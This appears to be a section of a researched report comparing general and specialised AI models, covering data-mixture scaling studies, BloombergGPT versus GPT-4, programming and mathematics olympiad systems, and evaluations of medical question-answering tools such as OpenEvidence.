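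Results from small experiments may not hold as training grows. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, specialised a general model with 7 billion parameters for medicine. In short training runs, web text that another model had rephrased worked better than web text filtered for quality. In longer runs the filtered text worked better, probably because the rephrased text was less varied.

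Researchers get firmer evidence when they vary the mixture themselves. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) did this for human languages in 774 training runs. They trained a model on equal parts of a target language and a second language, and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If it needed 84 billion, the second language had neither helped nor hurt. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. On average, the second language hurt, even when the two languages shared a script, and it hurt more when they did not. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B did not predict how much B helped A.

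Longpre and colleagues also separated the costs of breadth from its benefits by adding the number of languages, K, to the scaling law:

L = E + A·K^0.11·N^(−a) + B·K^(−0.04)·D^(−b)

Here D is the number of tokens per language. Extra languages raise the second term because they compete for the same parameters, and they lower the third because each language needs less text. To serve four times as many languages without making any of them worse, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data, which is 32 per cent less data per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so it rises 3.8-fold. Four separate models, each serving a quarter of the languages, would take four times the compute. On this fit, the combined model saves about 4 per cent of the training compute, but it runs 40 per cent more parameters for every word than a separate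 model would. Transfer between languages reduces the data needed, but the extra capacity offsets nearly all of that gain.

Broad data also cannot teach a distinction that the training task never rewards. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves this for an idealised language model. If the next word has the same probabilities in two states of the world, in every training context, the model can treat those states as one without increasing its loss. If the probabilities differ in a few contexts, merging the states adds a small penalty, which a pressure towards simpler models can outweigh. A model could be optimal on its training text and still confuse, say, two patterns on a scan that radiologists describe in the same words. The paper's experiments used tiny models, so it remains unclear how often this happens in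 large ones.

### Simpler tasks as stepping stones

A broad mixture may also help because it contains easier tasks that teach the parts of a hard one. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial problem based on parity, which is 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Their networks received 64 bits and four switches. Each switch was assigned a separate set of four bits, and the networks had to learn which ones. With one switch on, the right answer was the parity of its four bits, and with all four on, it was the parity of all 16.

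The 16-bit task is extremely hard to learn directly. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still gets only half of its answers right, so partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy. When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on this task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When they added the four simpler tasks in equal proportion, 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. The networks probably learned to compute the four small parities first and then only had to combine the four results. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned faster and succeeded more often than networks with one.

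Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. They note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. The simpler tasks were also exact components of the hard one, and a developer who knows a task's components could put them into a narrow training set without adding unrelated material. The experiment supports broad training only where nobody can list the components in advance.

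### Mixing in the task's data early

Developers usually save their specialised data for fine-tuning, after general pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. They mixed specialised data into general web text from the start of pretraining, as 1 to 5 per cent of the tokens, and then fine-tuned the model on the same data. They did this separately with three collections of about 300 million tokens each, on chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs.

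Compared with fine-tuning alone, early mixing lowered the loss by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry. Even these small reductions can match the gain from using a much larger model. On proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters and early mixing outperformed one with 3 billion that was trained on the proofs only during fine-tuning. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, early mixing closed only 23 per cent of the gap between the two sizes.

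The researchers explain the gain by overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. In fine-tuning, a model trains only on the small collection and begins to overfit after about five passes. In pretraining, the web text mixed in with the collection slows overfitting, and the model could go through the collection about 33 times and still benefit. But with only 3 million tokens of music, long pretraining repeated the data so often that early mixing could do harm. The company has a commercial interest in showing that data mixtures matter, and its method requires a customer to pay for pretraining. The result is still useful for comparing specialists with general models, because it shows that a small model pretrained on both broad and specialised data can beat a larger one whose developers added the specialised data last.

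### Dividing one model into specialists

If interference comes from limited capacity, a developer could first train one model on everything and then split it into specialists. Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) worked out when this is worthwhile in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They sorted web text into K = 16 clusters by subject. They pretrained one model on D tokens from all the clusters, made 16 copies, and trained each copy on D′ more tokens from its own cluster. The whole process uses D + K·D′ tokens. When a question arrives, a small program sends it to the specialist whose cluster best matches the question's wording.

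To find the break-even point, let L(D, D′) be the average loss over the clusters. Suppose the developer has trained the shared model on D tokens, has not yet split it, and can afford a small number δ of extra tokens. Spending them on the shared model changes the loss by about

δ × ∂L/∂D.

Splitting gives each of the K copies δ/K tokens, which changes the loss by about

(δ/K) × ∂L/∂D′.

Setting the two equal and cancelling δ gives

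K × ∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′.

Both derivatives are negative because more data lowers the loss. Splitting is therefore worthwhile when an extra token from a specialist's own subject lowers its loss by more than K times as much as an extra shared token would. With 16 specialists, for example, if a billion more shared tokens would lower the average loss by 0.001, a billion more tokens for each specialist must lower it by more than 0.016. The factor is 16 because a shared token trains the model for all 16 subjects, while a specialist's token trains it for only one.

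Early in training, a model uses shared data to learn grammar and other things that every subject needs, so splitting training by subject is wasteful. Once the model has learned these, the subjects compete for the same parameters. Larger models need more shared data before splitting becomes worthwhile, according to the law that Seto and colleagues fitted to models of 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A plausible reason is that a larger model can learn more subjects before they interfere with each other.

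The break-even point is the earliest point at which splitting is worthwhile, and a developer with a large budget should wait longer before splitting. As the budget grows, the best amount of shared training rises, but its fraction of the total falls. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a total of 720 billion training tokens, the best amount under the law is 340 billion shared tokens, which leaves about 24 billion for each specialist.

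An experiment by Seto and colleagues shows how capacity limits shared training. They trained a very small transformer to memorise two invented phone books of 80,000 random names and numbers. When the books were identical, sharing one network throughout training worked best. When the books had nothing in common, one network could not hold both accurately. If training time was short, the best plan was then to share a network for the first 20 to 40 per cent of training before splitting into separate networks. With twice the training time, splitting at the start also gave perfect recall.

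At large budgets, ordinary pretraining on real text would need up to 50 times as much data to match the loss of the split models. The multiple is this large partly because a single model of fixed size cannot learn every subject fully, which gives it a higher minimum loss in the fitted law. Near that minimum, extra data barely reduce the loss, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a huge multiple of data. On eight question-answering benchmarks, splitting improved accuracy by 1.5 to 2 per cent. Sixteen specialists of 2.7 billion parameters each beat a single model of 6.7 billion by 0.6 per cent for the same training compute. Only one specialist runs at a time, but all 43 billion parameters have to be stored.

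All these successful specialists began as general models and were specialized only in later training. When Seto and colleagues skipped the shared phase for models of 1.3 billion parameters, the specialists did much worse than either models split after that phase or a single general model. This held at all three training budgets they tried, up to 360 billion tokens in total. However, splitting from the start beat ordinary pretraining for a much smaller model, with 125 million parameters and 200 billion training tokens.

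A specialist trained from scratch can catch up with one built from a general model if it has enough data. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models that started from a multilingual model with models trained from scratch on one language. The models with multilingual training led at first, but the single-language models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Apple's from-scratch specialists had at most about 23 billion tokens each, so their poor results fit this pattern. The ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small models with plenty of Python fits it too. The point at which from-scratch models catch up varies with the general model used as the starting point, and it comes later for larger models.

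Few specialised fields have that much text. The collections that Baek and colleagues used would have to be 480 times larger to reach the lower figure. These thresholds come from language models learning language, so they do not apply to weather archives or genomes.

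## Finance, programming and mathematics

In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, trained a language model called BloombergGPT. The training data included 363 billion tokens of company filings, news, press releases and financial web pages that Bloomberg had gathered over two decades. It is one of the few companies with that much text of its own. Within months GPT-4, a general model, beat BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks on which both had been tested. General models later overtook more specialised systems in contest programming and olympiad mathematics as well.

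### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, describe a model with 50 billion parameters. Half of its training data came from Bloomberg's archive and the other half was 345 billion tokens of general text, and the model could still do ordinary language tasks. They compared it with three general models of the day on five public financial tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. BloombergGPT came first on four of the five and averaged 62.5 points out of 100. The best rival, BLOOM, averaged 54.4, although it had 176 billion parameters and its training used more than twice the computing power. Only a third of BLOOM's training text was English, which probably hurt it in these English tests. On Bloomberg's own collections for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country), BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the best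 rival 35.8.

GPT-4 was not among those rivals. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested it in July 2023 on eight collections of financial text, and compared its scores with the published scores for BloombergGPT and with those of small models trained for each task. Most of the scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds. Question answering is scored by accuracy.

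| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4, best prompt | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | – | 72 | 72 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in loan agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Finding relations between names | – | 47 | 56 |
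| Calculations from company reports | – | 78 | 69 |
| The same, in conversation | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they shared and lost on named entity recognition. The comparison is inexact because Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from its paper and could not run the model on their own test sets. Their version of the headline data had six categories instead of the nine Bloomberg used, so GPT-4's four-point lead on that task means little. Its leads of more than 30 points on news sentiment and conversational question answering are too large to be explained by such differences.

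The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did. They clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines, names and relations, and roughly tied with it on sentiment. Wu and colleagues use an invented headline, in which Mr Musk adds features to Twitter, to show why names are difficult. Whether "Twitter" counts as a company or a product depends on the labelling rules of whoever uses the output. A prompt with 20 examples conveys few of these rules, which gives fine-tuned models an advantage.

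Nearly all of these small models had learned from general text before they were fine-tuned, so their training was broader than their abilities. The exception was the model that scored highest on names, a conditional random field, an older statistical method for labelling words in sequence. It scored 83 after training on similar loan agreements but 17 after training on ordinary news, less than half of GPT-4's score without any examples. A bank that used it would have to label new data whenever its documents changed.

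No system in the table was ready to be used without supervision. Finance professionals answered 91 per cent of the calculation questions correctly, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4. ChatGPT, the weaker OpenAI model in the study, once found the right three figures in a report but added them up to $3,672 million, which was $1 billion too high.

Small models still do some of this work, but increasingly they are general models adapted to the task. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) found that small general language models could beat FinBERT, a model specialized for financial sentiment, with very little task data and sometimes with none. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) fine-tuned general models to identify the merchant from a line on a bank statement. A model with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 96.75, compared with 96.60 for one with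 4 billion and 94.75 for one with 0.8 billion, so larger models add little on a fixed task like this.

BloombergGPT's age was a further handicap, since its financial text ended in July 2022. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents a cheaper rival, put the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million and pointed out that markets change fast enough to make such a model outdated. Bloomberg would have had to pay for more training to keep the model current.

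### Two entries for the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. Judges run their programs on hidden test cases. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a specialised version of its model o1. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

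OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how its engineers specialised o1. They first gave it more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Then they designed a contest strategy by hand:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks for which the judges award points, and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs, run every program on them, and group the programs that give identical outputs.
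3. Rank the groups, using a learned score and the results on the tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the most that the rules allow, starting with the hardest subtasks.

Under contest conditions, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, in the middle of the human field. Fifty submissions picked at random would have scored 156, so the hand-built selection added 57 points. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer reasoning model, without the contest strategy. For each problem, o3 generated about 1,000 programs from the full text, and the researchers submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

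o3 had picked up a good part of the strategy in training. Where a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. Its engineers had not programmed it to do this. The case fits Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* about methods that build in human knowledge, and more closely than most, because the same company built both systems and gave them the same problems.

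Specialising o1 was still worthwhile for a team with only that model to work with. On CodeForces, a website that rates programmers by their contest results, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on code raised this to 1807, and the hand-built strategy raised it to 2214, a total gain of 541 points. After one further round of general development, o3 reached 2724, another 510 points higher.

The olympiad scores also show that o1-ioi could write most of the programs it needed but failed to select them for submission. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362.14, just enough for gold. That is only about 33 points below o3's score, so most of o3's lead under the original limit came from producing good programs more reliably or checking them better.

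Developers returned to hand-built strategies with the next generation of models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and added a procedure much like OpenAI's, with grouping, ranking and submission in rotation. The resulting system reached gold level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also adds specialised training on a large curated set of contest problems. So o3 made one specialised system obsolete, but developers with weaker models still gain by specialising them.

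### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

In July 2024 the best AI systems for olympiad mathematics were two specialized systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and had trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Its language model proposed extra points and lines to draw, and a program with fixed rules deduced what followed from them. Together the two systems solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and it took up to three days to solve some of them, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

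A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, scoring 35 points, the threshold for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Google's model was not entirely general, since its developers had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialized system from the start-up Harmonic, also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean. The general models removed the need for a separate geometry program and for people to translate the questions.

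School problems soon became too easy to tell the leading models apart. FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it in September 2026. The model is clearly general, since it also fills in tax forms, tests software and designs circuit boards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee ranked it first in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, another general model, in software engineering.

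OpenAI's models then moved on to unsolved problems. On 18 October 2026 they proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture implies that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Its key step is an auxiliary differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

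The local smoothing proof came after a much larger release on 6 October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. The problems come from most broad areas of mathematics, and no specialized system has shown comparable breadth within the subject. Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the paid version of ChatGPT.

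### What the proof checker contributes

Lean is itself a narrow tool. It takes a formal statement and a proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof. It cannot suggest a proof or judge whether a theorem is interesting. If general models depend on Lean, their success in mathematics is partly due to a specialized system.

AlphaProof depended completely on Lean, which provided the reward during training and checked every attempt. The general models of 2025 did not rely on Lean at the olympiad, where human graders read their proofs. In the local smoothing case, OpenAI had the Lean version a day after the proof, so Lean certified an argument that the models had already written.

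Lean's role in training is not public. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had not explained how its model was built or trained. He suggested that the company might simply have made skilful use of Lean and artificially generated training data in a field where a machine can check the answers, in which case the success would not reflect any general ability. This is a fair objection to treating the October release as evidence about general models, since OpenAI describes the system only as an internal frontier model. The objection is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which customers use for many other things. But a general model can still owe its mathematical skill to training against a checker, in which case one should not expect equal progress in fields without one.

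Verifying proofs in Lean matters more as the proofs get harder. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026 and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Few experts have time to review 722 papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the October results came with formal proofs, while Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 per cent. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

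People still have to confirm that the statement in a formal proof means what mathematicians intended, and to check how much it covers. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the theorem about this one space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers go further and argue that there are infinitely many such spaces.

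General models now do the translation that people did for AlphaProof. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in September 2026, producing some 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. The checker is still a narrow system and is still needed for certainty, but general models now do nearly all of the other work.

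### What the tasks have in common

These tasks all consist of text or symbols. A model can take a whole financial report, contest problem or theorem in its prompt and answer in the same form. Developers also have plenty of related training material, including code, textbooks, news and company filings, so broad pretraining covers much of what the tasks require.

In programming and mathematics, a machine can check many answers. This lets developers produce training signals without new human labels, and it lets a system make thousands of attempts and keep the best. Specialised systems can benefit in both ways too, as AlphaProof did. Automatic checking helps general models catch up mainly because it makes up for a shortage of expert examples, which a specialised firm might otherwise have kept to itself.

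Finance fits this pattern less well. No calculation can show whether a tweet is good news for a shareholder, so the labels are annotators' opinions. Compared with the small models, GPT-4 did best on calculations, which have one right answer and rely mostly on commonly known methods. It did worst on identifying names and relations, where the answer depends on one organisation's conventions. Both kinds of task are text, so a general model needs more than a task that can be put into words. It also needs to know the rules of that task, either from its training or because they fit into the prompt.

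### Larger, newer and broader at once

None of these comparisons shows that the winners did better because they were broader. The winners were also newer and had usually used more computing power. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have beaten BloombergGPT because it was larger. GPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback to follow instructions, while BloombergGPT had only been pretrained. o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version of o3 tested on the olympiad problems had more recent training data. AlphaProof and the 2025 models were given different problems under different time limits.

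In Bloomberg's own tests, by contrast, BloombergGPT, which had half its training in finance, beat general models of roughly the same generation on financial tasks, including one trained with more than twice the computing power. A reasonable interpretation is that the financial data gave BloombergGPT a real advantage, which a large enough difference in scale and later training then outweighed. The olympiad results are harder to interpret this way because o1-ioi was itself a general model with added specialisation.

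A controlled comparison would vary only the mixture of training data. The systems would have the same network design, number of parameters, training compute, data cutoff date and post-training method. At test time they would get the same tools, number of attempts and effort on prompts. For finance, one could train three 50-billion-parameter models on 569 billion tokens each, the amount BloombergGPT used. The first would see only financial text, the second half financial and half general, and the third only general. The all-financial model would have to go through Bloomberg's archive about 1.6 times to reach that total. The researchers would then test all three with prompts alone and again after fine-tuning on the same labelled examples, because Li and colleagues' results suggest that the best model can differ between the two tests.

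The missing experiments in programming are simpler. OpenAI could have run o3 with o1-ioi's selection strategy. It could also have given two copies of o1 the same amount of further training, one on code alone and the other on a mixture of subjects. Its paper reports neither experiment. In mathematics, the equivalent experiment would be to train the same model with and without feedback from Lean.

A bank choosing a product in 2023 did not need to know why GPT-4 was better at most of the work. General models may also be larger because they have a broader market, since a company that sells one model to millions of customers can spend far more on it than Bloomberg could on a model for finance. That is an advantage in funding, and these three cases of a general model overtaking a specialized one do not show whether a specialized model with the same budget would have matched GPT-4.

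## Medical questions

Doctors now ask language models about drug doses, test results and puzzling symptoms. The questions are text, as in finance, but a wrong answer can injure a patient. Medical researchers have also compared specialised models with the general models they were built from, a comparison that was missing in finance.

### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

For years the standard test was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Language models' accuracy on MedQA rose from 38.1 per cent in 2021 to 95.8 per cent in 2025, according to *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026).

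In 2023 one of the best specialised systems was Google's Med-PaLM 2. Google had fine-tuned one of its general PaLM models on medical tasks, at considerable expense, and prompted it with expert-written worked examples. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4, with only its prompts engineered using a method called Medprompt, beat Med-PaLM 2 by what it describes as large margins. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) puts GPT-4's MedQA score with Medprompt at 90.2 per cent. It suggests that early models needed medical pretraining because they were so small, and that newer, larger models can do without it.

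The comparison between GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 is weak evidence for that explanation because, as with BloombergGPT, the models differed in much more than their specialisation. GPT-4 might have done even better with the same fine-tuning. Med-PaLM 2 was itself an adapted general model, so a general model would have scored higher either way.

### The same model with and without medical training

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024) avoided most of these problems by comparing each of seven medical language models with its base model, the general model it was built from. The two models in each pair share a network design, a size and all of their original pretraining. The medical model was then trained further on biomedical text, so a difference in their scores measures the effect of that training.

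With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1 per cent of the comparisons, worse in 38.2 per cent, and statistically tied in the rest. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) extended the work to ten medical models and to questions about clinical notes. The medical models were better in 26.7 per cent of the comparisons on those questions and worse in 56.7 per cent. Fine-tuning both the medical and general models on the test task did not give the medical models a consistent lead either.

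Two precautions make these results more convincing. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt developed for the medical model could put its base model at a disadvantage. They also counted a win only when the difference was larger than chance would explain. Otherwise, a developer who tests a model on many tasks is likely to find some on which it appears to have improved.

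The medical models likely did poorly because their developers trained them on publicly available text, much of which the base models had probably already seen. The extra training would then have added little new information and could have made the models forget other things. The result therefore applies less to a developer with private hospital records.

Medical training sometimes helps. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues put 63 questions about HIV to ten models and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 5. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its small general model Gemma 3, scored 3.87 for reasoning, while Gemma 3 at the same size scored 3.51. The best model, the general Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.03, so medical training closed about two-thirds of the gap between a small general model and a leading one. Two larger medical models, Med42 and Meditron, scored 3.45 and 3.40, below the 3.68 of a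 general Llama model of their size. The benefit seems to depend on how developers train the model, but 63 questions are too few to conclude much more.

### OpenEvidence and UpToDate

The specialised products doctors use most today are search tools that include a language model. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI retrieve guidelines, journal articles or expert summaries and write an answer with references. The companies do not disclose which models they use or how they trained them. Both tools are narrow in their intended users and preferred sources, but they accept questions from every branch of medicine.

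More than 950,000 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in the journal JAMA. About 33 per cent of the questions concerned treatment and 14 per cent diagnosis. Most published tests of such tools cover diagnosis or exam questions, so they provide little evidence about treatment questions, the main use. Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 per cent of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where errors are hardest to notice.

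### General models win at NYU

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate on 1,000 public test questions. Half came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with criteria for scoring the answers. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the model that graded the answers and the winning model, and asked for judgements by doctors (*Peer Review File*, 2026).

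The team, at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, switched to newer general models and added a third test. This test used 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT during routine care. Three of twelve doctors rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The final paper appeared on 12 June 2026, and Dennstädt gives the scores in the news report *Medicine*.

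| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models won all three tests, but some wins were more convincing than others. On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence was three questions out of 500. The HealthBench margins were much larger, but the three general models in the table also served as the judges, and OpenAI's model came first on OpenAI's own benchmark. The researchers agreed with the reviewer that the doctors' ratings should be the main evidence.

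All twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, with agreement between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were by a single point.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84. If the four measures count equally and Claude scored about 3.5 for clarity, clarity alone would account for more than half of the gap between them. The researchers suggested that the tool's weakness was communication rather than knowledge. But in comments on low-scoring answers, doctors mentioned missing safety-critical information 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general model. These comments were optional, so the counts are only a rough guide. The systems did not differ significantly in how often doctors flagged their answers as harmful or invented.

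UpToDate refused to answer 19 per cent of the real questions, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for the general models. A refusal doesn't help the doctor, but it may be safer than a guess.

### OpenEvidence wins among its users' questions

Later in June, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in a single week. Software lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details. The researchers showed 149 doctors pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with the systems' names hidden. The doctors made 1,156 comparisons on questions from their own specialties, each time choosing the better answer or rating the two about equal.

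The main measure was the win difference:

(wins − losses) / comparisons

The score runs from −100 per cent, for a system that always loses, to +100 per cent, for one that always wins. Ties count as comparisons but not as wins or losses. In the main analysis, which used answers shown without citations, OpenEvidence came first on all five measures.

| Measure | OpenEvidence's win difference (percentage points) |
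|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 |
| Usefulness in care | +29.6 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 |
| Completeness | +30.9 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 |

OpenEvidence's 24.7-point accuracy margin is the share of comparisons in which doctors judged it more accurate minus the share in which they judged it less accurate. It does not measure how much more often OpenEvidence was right. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0 per cent of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7 per cent, and equal in the remaining 40 per cent. If only "much better" ratings count as wins, the overall margin falls to 9.6 points. There were no reference answers, so nobody knows how many of the preferred answers were correct.

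### Why the two studies reached opposite results

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | NYU team | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | 100 from users of the hospital's GPT | 620 from users of OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 doctors, with no known matching by specialty | 149 doctors, matched by specialty |
| Grading | A score for each answer | A choice between two answers |
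| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, in a browser | Through an API, a direct connection for software |
| Date of OpenEvidence's answers | September 2025 and February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Answer length | Left as it was | Left as it was, with separate results for longer and shorter answers |
| Public test material | MedQA and HealthBench | HealthBench, as a secondary check |

Each set of real questions came from people who had chosen one kind of tool, and they may have chosen it because it suited their questions. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the doctor and researcher Adam Rodman says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Eric Oermann, the senior author at NYU, said instead that his colleagues' questions were short and those in the other study were far longer. The 20 sample questions that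 Feng and colleagues published do not support this, since none is longer than a sentence.

The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence lost on it by more than 14 points at NYU, but won on accuracy by 14.1 points when Feng and colleagues showed doctors answers to 187 HealthBench questions. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, would tend to favour the general models in both cases. OpenEvidence says it chose not to train on such material. Contamination may therefore have inflated the general models' lead on the two public tests at NYU, but it cannot explain their lead on the hospital's private questions.

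When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the comparisons from their study, the models' choices of the best system mostly matched the doctors', although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and usefulness. Grading by language models therefore may not fully explain the HealthBench reversal. The difference could also come from HealthBench's fixed scoring criteria, which reward an answer for each listed point, whereas the doctors in the second study compared whole answers.

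Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still won by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length explains at most part of its lead. The NYU team refused a reviewer's request to match lengths, arguing that wordiness is part of what a doctor gets from a product. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product, but it makes it harder to tell whether the winning system had more medical knowledge.

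The second study is stronger in that it matched doctors to their own specialty, which should help them catch subtle errors. But its graders were highly self-selected. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2 per cent completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and they gave it a larger margin on accuracy (33.8 points) than the others did (22.6). Doctors without accounts still preferred it.

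Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first on NYU's real questions but did worse than OpenEvidence four months later. Newer general models therefore cannot explain the reversal, but a newer version of OpenEvidence could. The use of a browser could also explain it. The NYU team said the clinical tools had no public API and acknowledged that a browser may add hidden instructions or change an answer's format.

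### A third comparison

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the browser explanation. In its July 2026 version, the clinical products tested both by hand and through an API did worse by hand in every case. The API tests came a few weeks later, so product updates may have contributed to the difference.

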